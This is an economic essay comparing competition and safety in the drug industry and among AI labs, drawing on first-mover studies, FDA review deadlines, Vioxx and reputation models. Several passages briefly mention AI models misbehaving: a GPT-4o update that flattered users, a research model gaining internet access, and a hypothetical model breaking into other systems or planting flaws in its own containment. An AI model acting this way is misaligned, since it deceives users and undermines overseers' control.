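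Later drugs have also become cheaper relative to the market leader, at least in Britain. In another chapter of the OHE book, Towse and Leighton examined 100 drugs in 19 classes. Only two of the 21 later drugs launched between 1969 and 1979 matched or undercut the market leader's price, compared with 26 of the 37 launched between 1990 and 1998. Towse and Leighton think the main reason in the 1990s was that British doctors were under pressure to watch their budgets. By then the first company in a class had less time without competitors, and then had to defend its sales against cheaper drugs.

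### First in class and best in class

McKinsey's *Pharma’s first-to-market advantage* studied 492 drugs in 131 classes, launched between 1986 and 2012. In the tenth year after the first launch in each class, the first drug's share of sales was an average of six percentage points higher than those of later drugs. In a class of four drugs, that would give the first about 30% of sales and the others about 23% each.

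The first drug was the market leader in fewer than half of the classes, which McKinsey presents as a reason not to overrate being first. But the classes averaged nearly four drugs each, so if order made no difference, the first would lead in perhaps a third at most. A company would still rather be first than any particular one of its rivals.

The first drug gained a fairly large advantage if it was alone on the market for three years or more, and none if its lead was a year or less. Large companies that launched first gained more than ten percentage points of market share, while smaller ones ended up with less than an equal share.

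*Forecasting Market Share in the United States Pharmaceutical Market* (Régnier and Ridley, 2015) found that order of entry had a stronger effect among drugs of similar quality. The sample was 50 drugs that entered their markets second, third or fourth, most of which US and French authorities had judged to be little or no improvement on earlier drugs. The study measured each drug's highest monthly share of prescriptions in its first four years. With typical advertising and a two-year gap after the previous launch, the expected peak share was 34% for a second entrant, 17% for a third and 12% for a fourth. Each additional three months of delay lowered a second entrant's expected peak share by 0.9 percentage points.

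McKinsey, by contrast, found that coming fifth was not much worse than coming second. Both results can be right, because McKinsey's sample includes late drugs that were clearly better than the earlier ones, and such drugs can win despite their late start. The sample also leaves out drugs with sales of $100 million a year or less, so many late entrants that failed are missing. Order of entry matters a great deal when a late drug offers nothing new.

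A better product can outsell those that reached the market before it. Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, was the fifth of its class to launch, nine years after the first, and its peak annual sales were double those of its competitors, according to Reuters Events' *Which Is More Important for Commercial Success*. The article describes a study by Schulze and Ringel of the Boston Consulting Group, which compared 53 drugs in 15 classes by launch order, medical benefit and sales. In their own summary, *What Matters Most in Biopharma Commercial Success?*, Schulze and Ringel write that being best used to be as good as being first, but that this had become less true by 2013. McKinsey also found that the advantage of being first had grown, from five percentage points for launches before 2000 to ten for later ones.

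The size of the effect in the Boston Consulting Group study is harder to determine. Reuters Events reports that an average drug launched first did 8% worse than the best case, and a few lines later that it achieved only 40% of the best case. Both can't be true of the same measure. The figures on delay do agree with the other studies on the direction of the effect. A good drug launched two to five years after the first achieved 38% of its potential value, and one launched more than five years after achieved 17%.

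AI leads last for weeks or months, so on McKinsey's figures they should be worth nothing in the long run. Those figures measure leads in calendar time, but it may be better to measure a lead as a share of the time before copies appear. By that measure, a six-week lead in AI is similar to a three-year lead in drugs, since each is about a quarter of the time before a typical drug faces generic copies or an open-weight developer matches a leading model (roughly six months). Six weeks could be worth a lot if a lead is profitable because the product earns most of its money while it is new, but it is very short if the profit depends on doctors or software developers having time to form habits.

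### How OpenAI lost its lead in revenue

OpenAI had the best early position in the AI market. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in 2025 its revenue was still nearly three times Anthropic's. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in about $68 billion a year and OpenAI a little over $40 billion.

Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $4 billion in July 2025 to more than $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026). In the spring, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI for the first time. The Next Web attributes the growth to businesses that wanted Claude for writing software and, more recently, to the company's Mythos model for cybersecurity.

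In drug industry terms, OpenAI was first in class, and many business customers later decided that Anthropic was best in class. OpenAI's early sales therefore didn't give it a lasting lead, though its revenue roughly tripled while Anthropic overtook it. In a market growing this quickly, a company can lose first place without losing many customers, and most of the change here came from new spending, which went to Anthropic more often than to OpenAI.

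OpenAI's early lead may have lasted better with consumers than with businesses. In the app-store data described earlier, the leading assistants took few users from one another up to the end of 2025. Someone who has used ChatGPT for three years has a history of conversations there and may see little reason to leave. A business that uses a model through an API can switch more easily, though it would be wise to test the new model on its own tasks first.

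A business also doesn't have to choose only one model. A company might send its hardest programming work to the best model available and everything else to a cheap one. The hard work might be a fifth of its requests but three-fifths of its bill. When a better model appears, the company can move that three-fifths within days. The new leader quickly gains a large share, and can lose it just as quickly when the next better model appears. Patients can switch drugs too, but a doctor usually has to supervise the change, and it may take weeks to learn whether the new drug works.

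Anthropic's lead is vulnerable for the same reason. It won business customers with better models, so it will probably have to keep its models better to keep those customers. Two years of revenue figures from two companies can't confirm this, but they do show that a large sales lead in 2025 was not enough to stay ahead in 2026.

### A decisive lead from AI research

Korinek and Vipra described the usual argument for a decisive lead, a feedback loop in which each model helps its lab develop the next one sooner. Drug research has a similar effect on a small scale. Cockburn and Henderson found that a company with twice as many research programmes as one of the least diversified companies got important patents at a 20% higher rate per dollar, because discoveries in one programme helped the others. But that gain came from running more programmes at once, and a larger company could not repeat it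 with every new drug.

OpenAI has published some of the best figures on how much its AI contributes to research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

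Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

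The reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind are compatible because OpenAI counted tasks and Google DeepMind measured progress. If tasks of two to four hours made up all of a researcher's work, and handing them over and checking the results took no time, removing 46% of the work would make research about 1.85 times as fast. In practice, much research time goes into longer projects, checking takes effort, and experiments have to wait for chips. If half of a project's duration is spent waiting for experiments, an agent that did all the other work instantly could only halve the total time.

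Faster research also doesn't lengthen the leader's head start if every lab speeds up, but it can widen the gap in capability. If one lab is six months behind another on the same path, and each speeds up when it reaches the same level of capability, the second lab stays six months behind. When capability, on some measure, doubles every year, that makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as the follower. Once both labs' capability doubles every three months, the leader is four times as capable. A lead that is commercially minor today could therefore become very large even if it stays six months long.

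This wouldn't happen if followers could narrow the gap by learning from the leader's published results, hiring its staff or training on its model's outputs. Cockburn and Henderson's finding that rivals' successes raised a drug company's own productivity is mildly encouraging. But a lab that uses its best models internally for months before releasing them gives its rivals much less to learn from, and it has more reason to do this if the models are most valuable for doing research.

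Even a small chance of a decisive lead can affect how labs behave now. In Loury's model, a firm invests according to the prize's expected value. If an ordinary lead is worth $6 billion, and a lab believes there is a 5% chance that the next lead will be decisive and worth $600 billion, the expected prize is about $36 billion. About five-sixths of that comes from the possibility of a decisive lead. Such a lab would spend far more to be first than the sales records of drugs, or of AI models so far, could justify.

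## Does the pressure to launch lead to release before a product is safe?

Sunk costs are no reason to launch a product early, so the launch date should depend only on what the company would gain or lose by waiting.

Delaying a launch can use up time left on a patent or shrink a company's lead over other labs. If a large payment is due and the company can't make it, it may have to sell whatever it has ready. A rival may also launch first, which could reduce the company's sales for years.

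A lab may also need to show investors a finished product before it can raise more money. Suppose a lab needs $5 billion by June. If its new model is on sale by then, investors value the lab at $50 billion, and it gives up 10% of its shares. If the model is still in testing, they value the lab at $25 billion, and it gives up 20% for the same $5 billion.

### When to stop testing

A simple rule is to keep testing as long as the harm avoided by another month of tests is greater than the profit lost by launching a month later. Using the rule means putting a dollar value on injuries, which is uncomfortable but hard to avoid.

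Suppose a drug's patent expires on a fixed date, so each month of delay costs the company $30 million in profit. The company thinks there is a 10% chance the drug has a hidden fault, which would do $4 billion of harm before anyone noticed. If the fault exists, each month of further testing has a 20% chance of revealing it. The first month therefore avoids an expected $80 million of harm (10% × 20% × $4 billion). If the testers find nothing, the fault becomes less likely, and the next month of testing is worth less.

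Now take an AI model that would earn an extra $800 million for each month it is ahead of its rivals. There is a 10% chance that it has a flaw that would let criminals do $20 billion of harm, and each month of testing has a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it exists.

| Harm avoided by each further month of testing ($ million) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80 | 65 | 53 | 43 | 35 | 28 |
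| AI model | 1,000 | 526 | 270 | 137 | 69 | 35 |

The drug company should test for five months, because a sixth would prevent less than $30 million of harm. How long the AI lab should test depends on how its rivals catch up. If they will match the model in six months regardless of when the lab releases it, each month of testing costs $800 million, and the lab should launch after one month. If they can start copying the model only after its release, waiting only delays the income from a six-month lead. At a return of 11% a year, a month's delay then costs about $42 million, and the lab should test for five months.

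In both examples the company bears the full cost of any harm. If it bore only a tenth of it, the first month of testing would be worth $8 million to the drug company and $100 million to the lab. The drug company would launch at once, and so would the lab if its rivals were catching up on their own. The share a company bears depends largely on liability and reputation.

The public also loses when a good product arrives late. If the drug is worth $20 million a month to patients beyond what they pay, each month of delay costs $50 million in total, and three months of testing are enough. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimated that a 1992 law speeding up drug reviews was worth $5–19 billion to consumers and $11–13 billion to drug companies.

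### Drugs approved close to a deadline

Under that law, drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency aims to decide on applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for drugs that promise a real advance. For most others, it was twelve months at first and later ten.

The FDA's drug-review deadlines allow a test of whether hurried checking does damage. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved just before a deadline with other drugs, by the share that later left the market for safety reasons or got a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. The originally reported shares were 14% for drugs approved near a deadline and 3% for the rest.

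The FDA disputed the data, and Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black box warnings. He said the FDA's own records were missing many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. The gap is still large, but the percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few missing warnings can change them substantially.

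*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up covering more years, again found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that late in a review, officials short of time may neglect label wording and risk-management plans. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the follow-up contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. With corrected data, they found no robust or statistically significant link between approval just before a deadline and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so neither side was neutral.

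Later work by other researchers mostly supports Carpenter. In a 2017 study whose abstract appears in katheride's *Hot Topics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems, but drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. A quick review may mean that the evidence was clear. If so, the danger comes from having to finish a difficult review by a certain date, rather than from speed itself.

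It is also possible that difficult cases both take longer to review and cause more problems later, whatever the deadline. Holidays offer a partial check because their timing has no obvious connection with how difficult a drug is to review. About 20% of drug approvals come in December, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found similar surges at the ends of months and before national holidays in several countries. Drugs approved in these surges had more serious side effects, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed the most. Regulators may still choose which cases to finish before a holiday, but they would presumably choose the easy ones, which should make the drugs approved then safer.

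Evidence on total review length is more evenly balanced. *The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) covers 310 drugs approved between 1990 and 2001, when average review times fell from 31 months to under 17. According to AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more reports of serious side effects in the drug's first two years, and 11% more deaths among those reports.

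Grabowski (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, found no such link in drugs launched between 1992 and 2002. He allowed for how novel each drug was and how long it took to reach the United States after its first launch abroad. Olson had also allowed for both, so their results must differ for another reason, such as the databases or the exact years they used. Grabowski also points out that many serious side effects are too rare to appear in trials before approval, so reviewers won't find them by spending ten more months on the same trial results.

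The deadline studies are therefore fair evidence that last-minute decisions are worse. They don't show whether competition causes haste, because the pressure came from the regulator's deadlines rather than from rivals.

### Competition among scientists

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested the effect of competition directly, using research on the shapes of proteins. When two teams work on the same protein, the first to publish gets most of the credit, and each team decides when its work is good enough to publish. The field has a clearer record of quality than most because the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, scores every result by objective measures, such as how well the proposed shape fits the experimental data.

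In their model, a scientist who spends time *m* on a project expects a reward of

*e*<sup>−*rm*</sup> × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × *S*.

*P* is the project's potential importance, *Q*(*m*) is the quality of the work, which rises with time, and *S* is the share of the credit the scientist expects. The first term is a discount for waiting at interest rate *r*. The scientist should stop when the percentage gain in quality from another month no longer exceeds the month's interest plus the percentage loss of expected credit. Suppose another month would improve the work by 3%, but a rival has a 10% chance of publishing first and leaving her with half the credit. Waiting would cut her expected credit by 5%, so she publishes now, although she would keep working if she had no rival.

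More important projects attract more competitors, which makes everyone hurry, so the work on the most important projects should be the poorest. Importance (*P*) doesn't make anyone hurry by itself, because it multiplies the whole reward.

Hill and Stein found this pattern. They used what was known about each protein in advance to predict how often other scientists would cite the result, then compared projects near the top and bottom of that ranking. The top projects were about 60% more likely to be in a race, took over two months less to finish, and were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Among projects run by the same lab head, about three-quarters of the quality gap remained, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically clear.

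Adjusting for the size and complexity of the protein, in case important proteins are harder to work on, made little difference to the link between importance and lower quality. Some government-funded groups had the job of mapping many different proteins and cared less about publishing first. The quality of their work fell less as importance rose, which also points to competition as a cause. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition scientists believed they faced. Those who expected more said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

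The prize for winning these races isn't very large. The earlier study *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a result were 2.6% less likely to publish, though they also got less attention. A lab that expects to lose most of its sales to a better model has more reason to hurry than these scientists.

But the damage in structural biology is mostly financial and, unlike a heart attack, can largely be reversed. Other teams later redid much of the poor work, at about $120,000 per protein, and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost a total of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

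### Vioxx

Vioxx was a painkiller from the drug company Merck, used mainly for arthritis. It belonged to a new class of drugs, the COX-2 inhibitors, which were expected to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers of its type. Pfizer was developing a similar drug, Celebrex, at the same time.

Merck's patents on several of its best-selling drugs were about to expire, and it wanted to launch Vioxx before Celebrex reached the market. It forecast that Vioxx would bring in $889 million a year if it launched first and $278 million if it launched second, according to court evidence reported in NZ Herald's *Merck accused of rushing Vioxx*. David Anstice, a senior Merck executive, testified that the company had compressed and accelerated its clinical trials but denied that it had cut corners (Insurance Journal, *Merck Scientist Testifies on Concerns About Vioxx Safety, Pressure from FDA*,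 2005).

The forecast implies that delay would cost Merck far more if it let a rival launch first. If the $611 million annual difference lasted five years, a month of testing that let Celebrex launch first would cost Merck about $3 billion in sales. Once Celebrex had launched, another month would cost only about $23 million.

Merck applied for approval in November 1998, after testing Vioxx on 5,400 people, according to NPR's *Timeline* (2007). The FDA approved the competing drug Celebrex first, in December. In January 1999, Merck started a much larger trial, VIGOR, with more than 8,000 people, to see whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach than the older drug naproxen. The FDA approved Vioxx in May, long before VIGOR had results. FDA reviewers had already noted that the heart risk needed more study, according to The Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original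 NDA Review*, but the trials had recorded too few heart problems to draw a conclusion.

Merck gave the FDA the VIGOR results in June 2000. Patients on Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, according to CBS News' *Timeline Of Vioxx-Related Events*. Merck said this was because naproxen protects the heart. But in April its chief scientist, Edward Scolnick, had written privately that he was in "minor agony" over the risk. To settle the question, he proposed a trial comparing Vioxx with Tylenol in 20,000 patients. His development team objected that taking Tylenol for so long would be unsafe.

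In *Failing the Public Health*, Topol (2004) criticises Merck for never running a trial designed to measure Vioxx's heart risk, and the FDA for never ordering one. The FDA did not add the VIGOR findings to the label until April 2002. The question was settled by another Merck trial, which compared Vioxx with a placebo to test whether it prevented growths in the colon. Patients who had taken Vioxx for more than 18 months had more heart attacks and strokes, NEJM Clinician reports. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, after an estimated 20 million Americans had taken it. Later data suggested that even short-term use raised the risk, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Data* (2006).

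The court evidence supports the claim that competition with Celebrex made Merck hurry, but it is less clear that the hurry caused the harm. If Merck had waited for the VIGOR results, it would have launched at least 13 months later and lost about $300 million in sales, according to its own forecast of the effect of launching second. Doctors would have known about the heart attacks from the start. But the FDA let Vioxx stay on the market for four years after seeing those results, so it might well have approved the drug anyway.

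Much of the harm came after June 2000, when Merck was protecting its existing sales of Vioxx rather than trying to reach the market first. Those sales peaked at $2.5 billion a year, nearly three times what Merck had forecast if it launched first. Competition may still have mattered, since a warning could have led patients to switch to Celebrex. But a company with no competitor would also have had a lot to lose from a warning.

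The FDA denies that its faster reviews put riskier drugs on the market, and says it gave Vioxx a six-month review because the drug might be easier on the stomach. Vioxx alone can't show whether faster reviews let riskier drugs through, especially since it is famous because it turned out to be harmful. Its rival Celebrex reached the market first and is still on sale.

### Shorter tests for AI models

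The evidence on AI labs comes mostly from employees and outside testers speaking to journalists. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week, and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing looks like a response to an expected launch by Google, though the date alone doesn't prove it.

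In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, down from months. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. This could be true, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But automated tests mainly find the problems their designers thought of, and testers who have only a week will miss new kinds of misuse that take two months to find.

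That same month OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it sets itself for dangerous capabilities. A new clause allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another lab released a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

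The clause makes some sense under the launch rule. If criminals can already use a rival's model to break into hospitals, holding back a similar one prevents fewer break-ins. In the example above, the first month of testing might avoid $100 million of harm instead of $1 billion, which no longer justifies losing $800 million in profit. But one careless lab can lower the standard for the others. If several labs had such clauses, each could relax its safeguards a little after the last one did and still truthfully say that it had added little to the existing risk. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this, but the promise requires less when the rival's standard is lower.

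Labs have also released models before publishing their safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing it as experimental, and published its first model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card in August. Customers and outside researchers couldn't check the labs' safety tests when these models were released, though the labs may have run them by then.

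No study has compared many AI releases to find out whether the hurried ones caused more harm, as Carpenter and Olson did for drugs. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users, is an example of what researchers might look for in such a study. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because other tests and users' reactions looked good. It began withdrawing the update within days.

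A lab can withdraw a model quickly, so it can reasonably leave some testing until after launch, when far more people are looking for problems. This works best for faults that users notice and that do little damage at first. It works badly for a model that helps someone plan an attack in secret, and it doesn't work at all for open-weight models, since people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them.

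### Models held back in 2026

Labs sometimes hold back finished models despite commercial pressure. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

The pause is better evidence than a promise about future safeguards, because Anthropic is giving up possible sales now. It may be giving up less than it appears to, because while it is short of compute, a new model would take chips from other work, including serving customers who already pay for an older model. Anthropic could still charge more for the new model, though. The pause will be harder to maintain if a competitor releases a clearly better model before it ends.

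OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company now requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. These reviews may make it harder to release a model just to meet a launch date, though OpenAI can still change its own standard.

### Harm before the launch date

An AI model can harm outsiders while it is still in the lab, whereas a drug that hasn't launched can directly harm only the people in its trials. A model that can write software and use the internet could break into another company's computers during an experiment. If staff use it to write code, it could put security flaws into the systems meant to contain it. Someone could also steal it. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet, long before any customer could use it.

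A lab therefore has to apply the launch rule more than once. Before it lets a model use tools or help its staff, it should weigh the harm that more testing would avoid against the research time lost to that testing. Before release, it should weigh the remaining harm against lost sales. If a lab delays its launch by six months but lets the model work on its internal systems from the first day, the delay postpones only the risks that come from release.

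Competition can also shift the pressure from the public launch to the date when a lab's own staff start using a model. If a new model speeds up research, a lab loses more by keeping it from its staff than by keeping it from customers for a while. Outsiders are less likely to notice haste at this stage, because there is no launch date to compare with the date of the safety documents. OpenAI's review before staff use addresses this stage. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. That allows some time for testing, but much less than the months a GPT-4 tester needed to find that model's dangerous abilities.

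## Can a large investment give a lab reason to be careful?

A company may launch early to win future sales, but it can lose those sales if its product turns out to be dangerous. A company that expects to earn billions from the same customers over many years has a strong reason not to harm them.

### Future profit as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a company would keep a promise about quality that no court could enforce. In their model, managers care only about money, and customers can't check quality before they buy. If a company sells something worse than it promised, all customers know by the next purchase and never trust the company again.

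Let *m* be the yearly profit the company earns by charging more than its costs, *r* the yearly discount rate, and *K* the one-time saving from cutting corners. A steady income of *m* a year is worth *m*/*r* today, so the company keeps its promise if

*m*/*r* > *K*.

A drug company that earns $200 million a year from a drug and discounts future income at 10% has future profit worth $2 billion. If careless manufacturing would save it $500 million before anyone noticed, the company is better off being careful. If it earned only $40 million a year, its future profit would be worth $400 million and it would cut corners. A company whose price just covers its costs has no future profit to lose, so in this model some profit is necessary for quality.

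High profits normally attract competitors who cut the price. But customers in this model know that a company that charges too little will cheat, so they won't buy from it. Competitors therefore spend on brand names, advertising and equipment with little resale value, until the extra profit is only a normal return on that spending. Klein and Leffler compare such spending to collateral, because the company loses the value of what it bought if customers leave.

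A large investment gives a lab reason to be careful if the lab could still lose income from it. The money already spent on training doesn't add to this incentive, so a lab that spent $5 billion on a model that earns no more than its running costs lacks it. Assets with a good resale value also add little. A lab that has lost its customers' trust can lease its chips to someone else, but its brand is worth little.

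### Short product lives and thin margins

The bond is weaker if the profit is short-lived. At a discount rate of 11%, $200 million a year is worth about $1.3 billion over twelve years but about $100 million over six months. The $500 million shortcut would therefore be a mistake for a company with twelve years of protection but a good deal for one with six months.

That comparison is too harsh on AI labs, since customers who lose trust in one model may also avoid the lab's next one. Suppose a lab makes $100 million in profit every six months, as long as its latest model is competitive. If it has a 90% chance of staying competitive from one period to the next, its expected profits are worth about $690 million, enough to deter the shortcut. If the chance is 60%, they are worth about $230 million. A lab that doubts it can keep up therefore has less reason to protect its reputation. Expected growth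 has the opposite effect. Klein and Leffler note that a company expecting more customers later will behave well for a smaller premium today.

Thin profit margins give a company less reason to be careful, even if it expects to last forever. At a discount rate of 11%, a company that keeps 20% of its sales as profit has future profits worth almost two years of sales. If it keeps 1%, they are worth about a month of sales, and any shortcut that saves more than that is profitable even if the company loses all its future profits as a result.

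There is some evidence for this among generic drug makers, which compete mainly on price. The trade publication Drug Discovery and Development describes a study of 939 recalls at 64 firms over twelve years. Generic companies that faced more competition had serious manufacturing recalls more often, possibly because they spent less on wages, experienced staff and maintenance. The finding is a correlation, though, and generic makers may differ from other companies in other ways.

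Klein and Leffler also assume that customers discover a shortcut quickly. If a shortcut saves $100 million a year and nobody notices for five years, *K* is about $500 million instead of $100 million. If the chance that anyone ever notices is one in five, the expected loss is only a fifth of the future profit.

### What recalls cost drug makers

Share prices give a rough measure of how much a company loses when customers discover a fault. Researchers compare the share price around the announcement with the price they would have expected given how the rest of the market moved. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) applied this method to drug and car recalls in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. They found that shareholders lost more than the direct cost of recalling the products, according to Bernon, Bastl and colleagues (2018) in *Product recalls*. If a recall costs $50 million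 and the company's value falls by $300 million, investors must expect another $250 million of losses from lawsuits, lower sales or stricter regulation.

Economists have debated the size of the effect since at least 1988, when Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined an earlier paper. Bernon and colleagues report estimated losses from 0.4% to more than 10% of a company's value. In their own sample of 72 drug recalls between 2005 and 2014, the average loss over three days was 4.6%, with a margin of error from about 1% to 8%. Across all industries, recalls of products that could kill or severely injure people cost companies 6.7% of their value, compared with 0.5% for recalls unlikely to involve any harm. But the sample came from press coverage based on the Wall Street Journal, so it leaves out many minor recalls that investors may have ignored.

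Share prices can fall after a drug recall because investors expect stricter regulation, even if customers haven't lost trust. Dranove and Olsen (1994), in *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*, studied recalls just before 1962, when the United States tightened its rules on drug testing. Shares fell across the industry, but sales of other drugs didn't, and neither did the shares of European companies that did little business in the United States. Dranove and Olsen conclude that investors probably expected more expensive testing rules. After recalls in the 1970s and 1980s, only the company that recalled the drug lost value.

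The company's other products can suffer, however. *The Financial and Market Impact of Catastrophic Product Failure* (Zhang, 2006) found that the withdrawals of the diabetes drug Rezulin in 2000 and the cholesterol drug Baycol in 2001 each reduced sales of the maker's other brands and increased sales of competing drugs. Drug companies usually give each product its own name, which should limit the damage. Labs sell successive models under the same name, such as Claude or ChatGPT, so a serious failure could hurt them more.

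Even a new safety warning can be expensive. *Unpacking the Effects of Adverse Regulatory Events* estimates that a change to a drug's label costs its maker an average of $569 million to $882 million. The study attributes only $186 million of this to lower sales of the drug, and the rest to a decline in future innovation rather than to customers punishing the company.

These losses are large but may be too small to produce enough care. In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic (2021) estimates that reputation makes up 8.3% of a firm's value. For a lab worth $965 billion, as Anthropic was in spring 2026, the same share would be about $80 billion. But Jovanovic also estimates that welfare is only 26% of its best-case level, and proposes a tax on recalls combined with a steady subsidy to firms.

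The threat of a loss can also make a company slower to admit a fault. *Short-termism, Bad News Disclosure, and Public Health* (Kim, 2023) found that drug companies under more pressure from the stock market took longer to recall drugs, even when compared with companies working on the same drug. They also had 10% to 48% more reports of side effects. Merck's defence of Vioxx after the first signs of a heart attack risk may be another example. Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, doubted that shareholders' losses from recalls do much to prevent unsafe products. Most of the share-price studies can't settle whether these losses make companies more careful, because they measure the loss after a fault appears and not how careful companies were beforehand.

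### Who pays for safety when businesses use AI

Many people use a lab's model through another company's product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one lab that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots use the lab's model to answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, this damages the agency's reputation but not the lab's.

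The lab first decides how much to spend on making the model safer, and then negotiates a fee with each business. Each business can pay for more safety training of its own before it competes for customers. Additional training reduces accidents by less and less. The cost of serving a customer is

*c* = *a* + *b*/*n*<sup>β</sup>,

where *n* is the total amount of safety training, *b* is the extra accident cost at the starting level of training, and β is how quickly training reduces it. The remaining cost, *a*, is what even a perfectly trained model would leave.

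Competition gives the businesses an extra reason to invest. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from the others. The agency gains when those customers switch, but the industry as a whole does not. If the agencies' services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the training halves the accident cost, the formulas imply that two agencies each aim for about 15% more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five agencies, the figure is about 53%.

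More competitors don't necessarily make the product safer, though. Each of the five agencies has fewer customers than each of the two had, so it gains less from reducing accidents. In the same example, going from two agencies to five lowers each agency's safety target by about 17%. With many more agencies, total safety can rise again, because the lab's own safety work helps all of them and the lab can collect a fee from each.

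The lab may spend too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose an improvement would cost the lab $60 million and save its customers $100 million. If the lab can negotiate for only half of that saving, or $50 million, it won't make the improvement, although everyone could be better off if the customers paid more. Tsoy finds that this problem is smaller when customers pay a flat subscription than when they pay per token. A subsidy or a minimum safety standard could also help, but a standard that is too strict could drive the lab out of the market.

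The model is a good account of everyday failures that embarrass a business in front of its customers. But it includes only one lab, and the competition is between that lab's customers, so it can't show whether competition between labs makes them more careful. Tsoy also says that the analysis "does not account for catastrophic risks posed by the models". Its main measure of welfare also leaves out consumers' injuries, except where they cost a business money.

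### Victims who aren't customers

In Klein and Leffler's account, customers punish a careless company because it sold them a bad product. When an AI model harms outsiders, the lab's customers have less reason to leave, and some might prefer a model with fewer safeguards because it refuses fewer of their requests. The lab could still lose sales if the public is angry enough, or if businesses take the harm as a sign that the model is unsafe for them too.

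The company also loses less if nobody can tell who was at fault. The magazine Regulation (1987) described a study of airline crashes in which the airline's shares fell by an average of 2.4% after crashes caused by pilot error and didn't react to other crashes. Klein and Leffler make a similar point about products when customers can't tell who made them. If four labs look equally responsible for a $4 billion loss of sales, the lab that caused it loses only $1 billion, and each of the others loses the same amount however careful it was.

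Tracing an AI-assisted attack could be difficult. An attacker might use one lab's model to find a security flaw and an open-weight model to write the code that exploits it. A lab can check its own records of how people used its model, but it may not want to publish evidence against itself.

A lab may also lose less from a fault if its competitors' models share it. *Wealth effect of drug withdrawals on firms and their competitors* (2002) found that shareholders lost less when many companies withdrew the same type of drug and patients had substitutes. If all the leading models can be tricked in the same way, customers who are unhappy with one have little reason to switch to another.

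### Damage larger than the company

Courts can make a company pay people who were never its customers, which partly makes up for the weakness of reputation. But a company can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it cost only $30,000. Similarly, an electric company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

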